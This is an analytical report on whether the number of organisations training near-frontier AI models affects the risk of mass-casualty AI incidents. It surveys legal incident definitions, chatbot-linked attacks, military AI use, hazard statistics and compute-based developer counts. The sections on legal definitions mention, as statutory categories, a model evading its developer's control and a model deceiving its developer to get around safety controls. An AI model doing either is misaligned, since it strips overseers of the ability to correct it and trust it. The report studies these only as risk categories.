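# Does the number of organisations training near-frontier AI models predict the risk of mass-casualty AI incidents?

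## The claim and what is needed to judge it

Only a few organisations can train AI models as capable as the best in existence. Researchers, company executives and governments disagree about whether the world is safer with few such organisations or many. The worst outcome at stake is a mass-casualty incident, meaning a single event that an AI system materially contributed to and that kills or seriously injures at least a stated number of people.

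People who want fewer developers give three reasons. First, each organisation that trains a powerful model makes its own mistakes in building, testing and guarding it, so each new one adds another chance of a serious failure. Second, a company that expects a competitor to finish first has a reason to cut its testing short. Giving up safety for speed in this way is usually called "racing". Third, more developers means more places from which a terrorist could obtain or steal a capable model, and the terrorist needs only the least careful of them.

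People who fear concentration argue that if two or three companies supply nearly all the world's AI, a single flaw can reach hospitals, banks and power grids at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a method. Fewer developers may also build larger systems, since the same chips and money would go into one model instead of several. And if only one company or government had advanced AI, nobody else could check its claims or defend against it. Someone who holds this view can accept that more developers will have more accidents, and still prefer more developers because each accident would be smaller.

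Both claims can therefore be true at once, and the dispute is largely about which effect is bigger.

### The terms

In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains its own large AI models rather than adapting or using another organisation's. These models consist mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts its data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

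Compute is useful for counting developers because it is expensive and leaves traces in chips and electricity. But it is an imperfect proxy for capability. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

The frontier is the set of most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A developer is near-frontier if its best model is within a stated distance of the frontier, measured in training compute or months of lag. The developer count, N, is the number of near-frontier developers. A developer that stops improving its models drops out of N as the frontier advances, but its old model is still just as capable, so N does not count everyone who holds a dangerous model.

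Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run the model and modify it. Releasing such a model gives many people access at once but does not increase N, because the people who download it have not trained a model themselves.

An accident is harm that no one intended, including harm from an AI system that acts outside its instructions. Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. These correspond roughly to the "malfunctions" and "malicious use" of Bengio and colleagues, who also include systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. They report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

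### Predicting and causing

The number of organisations training near-frontier models could rise and fall with the risk without causing any of it. After OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, appeared in 2022, the number of developers, the capability of their models and the use of AI all rose together. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could by then reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Under 35 per cent had released a commercial product, and the count does not show how many could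 train a near-frontier model.

If the chance of a mass-casualty incident depended only on capability and use, it would still correlate strongly with N, because N rose along with both. Forecasters could use that correlation as long as the three kept moving together. But a government could not reduce the risk by merging two developers, because the merged company could train the same models for the same users.

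The causal claim is about how risk would change if N, the number of organisations, changed and everything N doesn't influence stayed the same. Whether to test it by comparing periods or countries with equal capability but different N depends on why capability grew. If rivalry drives companies to train better models sooner, part of the growth in capability is an effect of N, and holding capability fixed leaves out part of N's effect on risk. If cheaper chips and published methods raised both N and capability, holding capability fixed is the right correction. A few years of data in which everything increased cannot show which explanation is right.

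### Measuring the risk over time

"Risk" needs a period attached to it, and the hazard rate supplies one. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it h(t), and cut a period into many short steps of length Δt. The chance of getting through one step without an incident is about 1 − h(t)Δt. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives a product that approaches exp(−H) as the steps shrink, where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. The chance of at least one incident is what remains:

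P = 1 − exp(−H)

If the hazard is 2 per cent a year for ten years (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), then H = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and P = 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. Doubling the hazard raises H to 0.4 and P to about 33 per cent. P less than doubles because some of the added incidents would fall in decades that already had one.

Unlike probabilities in general, hazards from different sources can be added, so an analyst can estimate the hazards from accidents and misuse separately and sum them. The claim against having more developers is that the total hazard, h, rises with the number of developers, N. The rise need not be proportional. The tenth developer might add as much hazard as the second, or hardly any.

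P also leaves out the size of the incident. If concentration makes failures rarer and larger, cutting N could lower the chance of an event with a hundred deaths and raise the chance of one with a million. The answer could therefore depend on how many deaths count as mass-casualty.

### An old dispute

OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, then the dominant AI laboratory, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Mint. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), which reports on the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, recounts that Musk and Sam Altman, two of the founders, had spent weeks discussing their fear that AI would be controlled by profit-seeking giants, especially Google. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper by Oxford researchers, had already reached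 the opposite conclusion, using a mathematical model of a race to argue that fewer teams mean less danger in most situations.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. That copy has "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible", which implies that wide distribution can conflict with safety. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, acknowledged this conflict in a January 2016 email that later became public through the lawsuit. He wrote that if an unsafe AI were easier to build than a safe one and could improve very fast, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with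 enough hardware.

OpenAI's announcement also argues that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interest. This is an argument for having the right leader, and it would hold even if there were only one developer.

The attempt to create a counterweight to DeepMind led to at least five new organisations, counting OpenAI itself and four founded by people who later left it. Musk left in 2018, having written in an email that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report from the trial, and he now has his own developer, xAI. Dario Amodei left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic because, in his view, OpenAI had become too commercial. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded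 Thinking Machines Lab. Control can stay with a few people even as the number of developers grows. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the future of AI still depends on "a remarkably small group" of people.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, OpenAI still argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that many companies should be able to succeed. But the same competition also creates pressure on OpenAI. The company asks for shared safety standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and it says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

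Altman laid out the alternatives for his employees in October 2026, at a meeting known from The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) gives the details:

- An international body, on the model of the United Nations agency that inspects nuclear sites, would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. Altman reportedly favoured this.
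- The leading laboratories would merge into one organisation like CERN, the European physics centre. With no competitor left, the incentive to release ever stronger systems without enough safety controls would disappear.
- One company would be first to build an AI that improves itself, and would use its growing wealth to cut every rival off from chips. Altman called this outcome "terrible".

The merger and the takeover both leave a single developer at the frontier, but he used his harshest word for the takeover. He evidently cares about how the number of developers fell to one and who oversees the one that remains, as well as the number itself.

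### What turns on the answer

Competition authorities have to decide whether leading developers may merge, or even work together. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had cooperated on safety for several weeks, and that their worries about competition law made many people suspect other motives. Authorities have a reason to allow mergers or cooperation they would normally forbid if more developers mean more danger, but their usual suspicion of large mergers also serves safety if concentration is the greater danger.

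Licensing raises the same problem because it can make entry harder. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. The bill would let the US Commerce Department halt training or use where AI could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also require at least two independent safety assessments a year. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia object that such rules weigh too heavily on new developers. Infobae reports that their companies also object to a self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing, saying it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. These objections may be self-serving, but it is plausible that a safety rule can lower N even if it doesn't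 limit N directly, because large companies can bear a fixed compliance cost more easily.

Three other decisions partly depend on the answer. A developer considering an open-weight release must weigh wider access against dependence on a few suppliers. Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips may keep foreign developers away from the frontier, and may also leave fewer organisations with the capability. States considering a single joint project would be deciding whether to have only one organisation at the frontier. Each measure would also change things other than the number of organisations, so even a firm answer about that number would not settle these decisions.

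The first step in judging the claim is to define a mass-casualty incident, because thresholds of fifty and one million casualties may give different answers. The second is to set a rule for counting developers. The number of developers might then affect risk in several ways: each could have its own accidents, rivalry could change how careful they are, access could spread to more people who intend harm, and concentration could bring its own dangers. These mechanisms can be tested against the long records of other hazardous industries and the short record of AI developers. The last step is to combine the effects into an estimate and assess how much of it the evidence supports.

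## Deciding what counts as a mass-casualty AI incident

Legislators in California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In the European Union, a single death is enough for a "serious incident", but the EU uses that term mainly to determine when a company must file a report. The rules also differ on what the AI must have done, and an incident that doesn't meet that condition is excluded no matter how many people die.

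### The legal definitions

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

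- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law leaves out information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the US federal government.

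These conditions exclude many cases. Suppose a chatbot helped someone build an ordinary bomb that killed 200 people. On a plain reading, SB 53 would not class this as a catastrophe, because the bomb is not one of the listed weapons, a human carried out the attack, and the model never escaped anyone's control.

New York eventually adopted the same definition. The bill that its legislators first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), instead used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. It did not require a single incident, so deaths at different times could in principle have counted together. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial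 factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold of more than 50 people, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also copies California's list of model behaviours and its exclusions, and adds that a fall in share prices does not count as damage. An earlier draft of California's law set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California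 State Assembly analysis.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives no damage figure. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law (European Commission, *Article 3*).

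Developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under the code, they must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious disruption of infrastructure within two days. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. The Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

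| Definition | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53 and the final RAISE Act) | More than 50, in one incident | More than $1 billion | Model materially contributes through a listed behaviour |
| Critical harm (RAISE Act as first passed) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Developer caused or materially enabled the harm, with a further test if another person inflicted it |
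| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | One | Serious harm, no figure | AI system leads to the harm directly or indirectly |
| Reportable incident (EU Code of Practice) | One | Serious harm, no figure | As in the Act, or a reasonable suspicion of it |

### The number of casualties

In many kinds of disaster, the number of events with more than x casualties falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), where α describes how quickly events become rarer as casualties increase. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 then multiplies the number of qualifying events by 2^α. If α were 1, for illustration, both states' change would double the number of recorded catastrophes without making anyone less safe. With the same α, raising the threshold from 50 to one million would divide the number by 20,000.

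A low threshold produces data sooner, but mostly about smaller events, and the number of organisations may affect these differently from the largest ones. It makes sense to set the threshold at more than 50 casualties, as the American laws do, and to report much larger events separately.

The laws' alternative test of $1 billion in damage is less useful here because a cyberattack on a payment network could cost that much without injuring anyone.

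### How much the AI must have contributed

The simplest causal test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, takes this approach and counts indirect causes. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the software can be a cause of the patient's death even though the doctor chose the treatment.

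The test is harder to apply to an attacker who could have learned the same things from a manual. Suppose 10 per cent of would-be attackers succeed without AI and 15 per cent succeed with it. That increase of five percentage points is the AI's uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If the AI never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have worked, the chance that any one successful attack needed it is:

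(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

A third of the successful attacks would not have happened without the AI. A court that asks whether the AI was more likely than not to have been necessary would still answer no in every case, because the probability for each attack is only a third. Using that test to measure risk would mean counting none of the attacks, so it is better to count each one as a third of an incident.

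Applying a but-for test to one developer at a time also makes the result depend on the number of developers. If five companies offer equally helpful chatbots, an attacker turned away by one would use another, so no single company's model is necessary and the attack counts against none of them. If only one company offered such a chatbot, its model would be necessary and the same attack would count against it. To study the effect of the number of developers, an analyst has to ask what would have happened without any such AI, and ask separately what would have happened with fewer developers.

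The American wording, "materially contribute", is looser and can cover an AI that made an attack larger or faster without being necessary to it. Neither state's law specifies how large a contribution must be to count as material, so courts may have to decide.

### Attacks whose planners used a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven people with minor injuries. Police said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to set them off. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. His use of the chatbot is well established, but there is little sign that he needed it. The case falls far short of the American threshold, and the exclusion for public information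 would probably apply as well. It is doubtful that the case would count even under the EU's wording, because the only death was from the gunshot.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when he set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. According to a federal criminal complaint against a man accused of supplying him with chemicals, Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. If the answers helped him build the bomb, the bombing could meet the EU's "directly or indirectly" test. A but-for test is harder to meet, since he also had a human helper and presumably other sources.

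The shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had far more victims. The attacker killed eight people and injured more than two dozen. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content, but had decided at the time that the case did not meet its standard for alerting the police. The ban shows that the company had a warning, but not that anything the model wrote helped the attacker plan or carry out the shootings. Even if it had, the shootings would not meet SB 53's criteria, because there were fewer than 51 victims and a shooting by a human is not among the behaviours the law lists.

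### Deaths spread over many users

Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in chatbots. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If a court found that it did, the death would fit the EU's definition of a serious incident, leaving aside where it happened. It would not count under SB 53, and neither would a hundred similar deaths, because they would not arise from a single incident.

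The total could nonetheless be large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. But the estimate does not show whether those conversations lead to more deaths or fewer. To find out, researchers would have to compare death rates among similar people who do and do not use chatbots.

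Such harms are serious, but counting incidents is a poor way to measure them. The harm depends heavily on how many people use a product and how the product behaves. Two companies with 400 million users each could do the same damage as one company with 800 million.

### Military use

The record looks very different if strikes in war count. On 31 October 2023 an Israeli air strike on Jabalia, in Gaza, killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israeli officers had used an AI-assisted audio tool to estimate his location from his phone calls. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, estimated that the strike killed more than 125 civilians. If the report is right, this was a single event with over 50 deaths in which AI helped to choose where the bombs fell.

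Yet it meets none of the legal definitions. The audio tool was not a frontier model, finding a target for human officers is not among the behaviours SB 53 lists, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military purposes.

AI's part in other strikes is harder to establish. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the officers' account is accurate, it does not link the system to the death toll of any particular strike.

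The US campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same problem. A strike on 28 February hit a girls' school in Minab, and Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths. American commanders confirmed that their forces used AI tools to sift data during the campaign, but according to news reports, a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated information about the site. The reports did not establish that an AI system had selected the school. Even if one had, SB 53 would exclude the strike as federal activity, provided the strike was lawful.

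It is better to count military deaths separately from deaths in accidents and terrorism. There is a good argument for including them, because armed forces may be where AI contributes to the most deaths, and leaving them out would make the technology look safer than it is. But the number of military deaths depends mostly on how many wars there are and how governments choose to fight them, so a combined tally would hide any effect of N on accidents or terrorism. The military tally is useful when considering what a government with a monopoly on advanced AI might do.

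In the main tally, a mass-casualty incident is a single non-military event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people and that an AI system made substantially more likely or substantially larger. None of the civilian cases above qualifies.

### What an empty record can rule out

Suppose that no such incident has happened in 40 developer-years, where a developer-year is one developer near the frontier for one year. Ten developers over four years would make 40. If each developer has a constant yearly hazard λ, the chance of no incidents in T developer-years is exp(−λT). The highest hazard that the record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce an empty record only 5 per cent of the time:

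exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With T = 40, the upper limit is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent per developer-year. Ten developers at that hazard would together have about a 53 per cent chance of causing at least one incident in any given year. The true hazard could be a thousand times lower than this limit, but four years without an incident cannot rule out that a disaster is more likely than not each year.

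Ten developers would need 30 years without a mass-casualty incident to bring the limit down to 1 per cent per developer-year. The calculation assumes a constant hazard, but earlier models were much less capable. If only the last ten developer-years involved models that could contribute to such an incident, the limit rises to 30 per cent.

Finding out whether N changes the hazard is harder still. If doubling the number of developers raised the world's total hazard from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without an incident would fall from 90 per cent, or exp(−0.1), to 82 per cent, or exp(−0.2). Someone who began with even odds between the two hazards would, after ten years without an incident, still give the higher one a probability of about 47 per cent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it would take 300 such years.

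A disaster would not settle the matter either, though people would surely treat it as much stronger evidence than it is. Exactly one incident in those ten years is 1.8 times as likely at the higher hazard as at the lower one, so it would raise a 50 per cent probability of the higher hazard to about 64 per cent.

### Near misses

More frequent events, such as near misses, are much easier to compare. If near misses rose from 20 a year to 40, the increase would be clear within a year, because a year with 40 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand years if the expected number were still 20. However, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines a near miss as any case that might have become a serious incident but did not, which is broad enough that two companies could count near misses very differently.

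The American laws will collect few reports of incidents that injure nobody. The New York State Senate's bill, as first passed, required developers to report stolen models, failed safety controls and unprompted autonomous behaviour, even if nobody was injured, when the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final version and California's law each list four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody might therefore go unreported under these laws, while the EU's code would require a report within five days if the breach was serious.

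Researchers will also see little of what the states do collect. California exempts individual reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Researchers cannot tell from anonymised totals whether new developers have more incidents than established ones, or whether each developer's rate changes as more organisations train near-frontier models.

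The hazard of a disaster equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the share that become disasters. If extra developers double the rate of near misses and that share stays the same, the hazard doubles. If the extra near misses are mostly minor, or if companies learn from one another's mistakes, the hazard rises by less. Even with better data, nobody can measure the share directly when there are no disasters to count, so any estimate has to come from a model of how incidents happen and from industries with longer records.

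## Counting the developers near the frontier

The number of developers near the frontier in late 2026 ranges from two to 13, depending on the counting rule. A rule can be based on a fixed amount of training compute, distance from the largest training run, lag in capability, or a legal definition.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A company can work out before training starts whether its model will cross the threshold, and nobody has to agree on a test of capability. But the threshold doesn't rise as frontier models use more compute. Only a handful of models exceeded it in 2023, and a model that barely exceeds it today is far from the largest.

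By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The 33 come from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the oil company Aramco. A later Epoch AI table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the number of developers to 13.

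Most of these figures are estimates, because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch estimates it from hardware or cost, or from scores on standard tests if neither is available. When Epoch tried using test scores for models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are all within about 10 per cent of the line, so the count could easily be 10.

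Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP leaves only xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is included because of Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *AI Models* labels that model's compute estimate "speculative", which means the true figure could be 30 times larger or smaller. OpenAI and Google have very probably crossed 10²⁶ too, but Epoch's table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or the other leading closed models of 2026.

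A relative threshold moves with the frontier. One version counts developers that have trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five developers reach it: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The highest published estimate for a Google model is exactly at the threshold, and that model dates from 2023. Meta qualifies through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch made its estimate.

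This rule depends heavily on how much compute the largest training run used, which companies keep secret. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run by November 2026 would be around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold would then be 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only xAI has a known model above it.

### Lag in capability

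Compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for its predecessor's. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, scored 146 with less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's estimated compute.

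With the ECI, we can instead count developers by lag, the time between another company reaching a score and the developer releasing its best model with the same score. In Epoch's table, which runs to May 2026, four developers were within three months of the frontier: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 155 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that score in February. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Alibaba were about five and six months behind. Z.ai was eight months behind, since its GLM-5.1 only matched GPT-5 from August 2025. These are minimum counts, because they leave out newer models from xAI and DeepSeek.

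The figures in months are less exact than they look. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Epoch's confidence interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range equal to about nine months of progress at that pace.

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held the top score at any time between August 2025 and June 2026. By September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At the same pace of progress, that two-point gap is equivalent to about seven weeks.

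### A legal category

California's SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI very probably all qualify, judging by their computing power. Each had the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 per cent of their peak would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

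The legal category is useful because companies must themselves determine whether they belong to it, using figures that outsiders can't see. But its revenue test is a poor fit for a study of risk, because a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a model far above 10²⁶ FLOP and still not be "large".

| Counting rule | Latest usable data | Count | Developers |
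|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | September 2025 | 13 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai, Aramco, Alibaba |
| Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | July 2025 | 2 | xAI, Anthropic |
| Within tenfold of the largest known run | July 2025 | 5 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Within three months on the ECI | May 2026 | At least 4 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |
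| Within about six months on the ECI | May 2026 | At least 6 | The same four, Moonshot AI, Alibaba |
| Large frontier developer under SB 53 | Inferred from compute and revenue | Probably 5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI |

The six-month capability rule is the best of these for judging risk, because an accident or an attack depends on what a model can do rather than what it cost to train. It gives an N of roughly six to eight, allowing for xAI and DeepSeek. A regulator that needs to know about a model before it exists would still have to use compute.

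### Is the number rising?

At the end of 2023, three developers (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) had models on Epoch's list of those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, 12 developers did. Much of that increase was bound to happen, because chips improve and a fixed amount of compute becomes cheaper every year.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross such lines by the end of 2028. Their median is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with an interval of 45 to 148. They arrived at these figures in four steps:

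1. They projected the world's total AI compute, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of an earlier forecast of 3.4 and the 6.3 seen in past training compute, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assigned 40 per cent of each year's total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.
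4. They drew the largest model's share of training compute at random from a range centred between 5 and 50 per cent, filled each size band with models until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times.

The result is quite different for a threshold that moves with the frontier. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Total compute and the largest run grow together, so the number of models near the frontier depends on how developers divide the compute rather than on how much there is. If the largest run uses 10 per cent of the year's training compute, at most ten runs of that size are possible, however large the total.

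Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and chose the distribution of the largest model's share to reflect this. So their forecast isn't evidence that the number of such developers is growing.

So far the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP has held up well. Its medians were 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, when Epoch's list had 33. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the median for the end of 2025 was seven models, with an interval of 3 to 11, but Epoch's published estimates put only three above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The shortfall may be real, or companies may have disclosed too little for Epoch to make estimates. The medians for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 24 above 10²⁶, and the same lack of disclosure makes them very hard to check.

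In the paper's own test, the model's 90 per cent intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model had been fitted to data from those same years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Both forecasts use Epoch's database, so they do not independently confirm each other. The paper also forecasts that the number of models near the largest training run will grow by only 11 per cent a year, to 11 in 2030.

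None of these figures forecasts the number of developers. OpenAI trained eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for 19. At the list's average of 2.75 models per developer, 165 models would mean 60 developers, but the 13 developers already above the line could also produce them by training about 13 each. The flat trend near the largest run is a better guide to N than the steep trend above a fixed line, and it suggests that the number of developers near the frontier is growing slowly if at all.

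### How far behind open-weight models are

The developers just behind the leaders are mostly Chinese companies that release their models' weights. Epoch found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may understate the lag.

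Cyber tasks matter more for misuse, since the lag of open-weight models on these tasks is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

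AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

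It is too early to conclude that the gap is closing. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had a cyber lag of six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their two figures do not show that the lag has grown, but they provide little evidence that it is still shrinking.

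### Measuring concentration

N gives a company with 40 per cent of the market the same weight as one with 5 per cent. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, takes size into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

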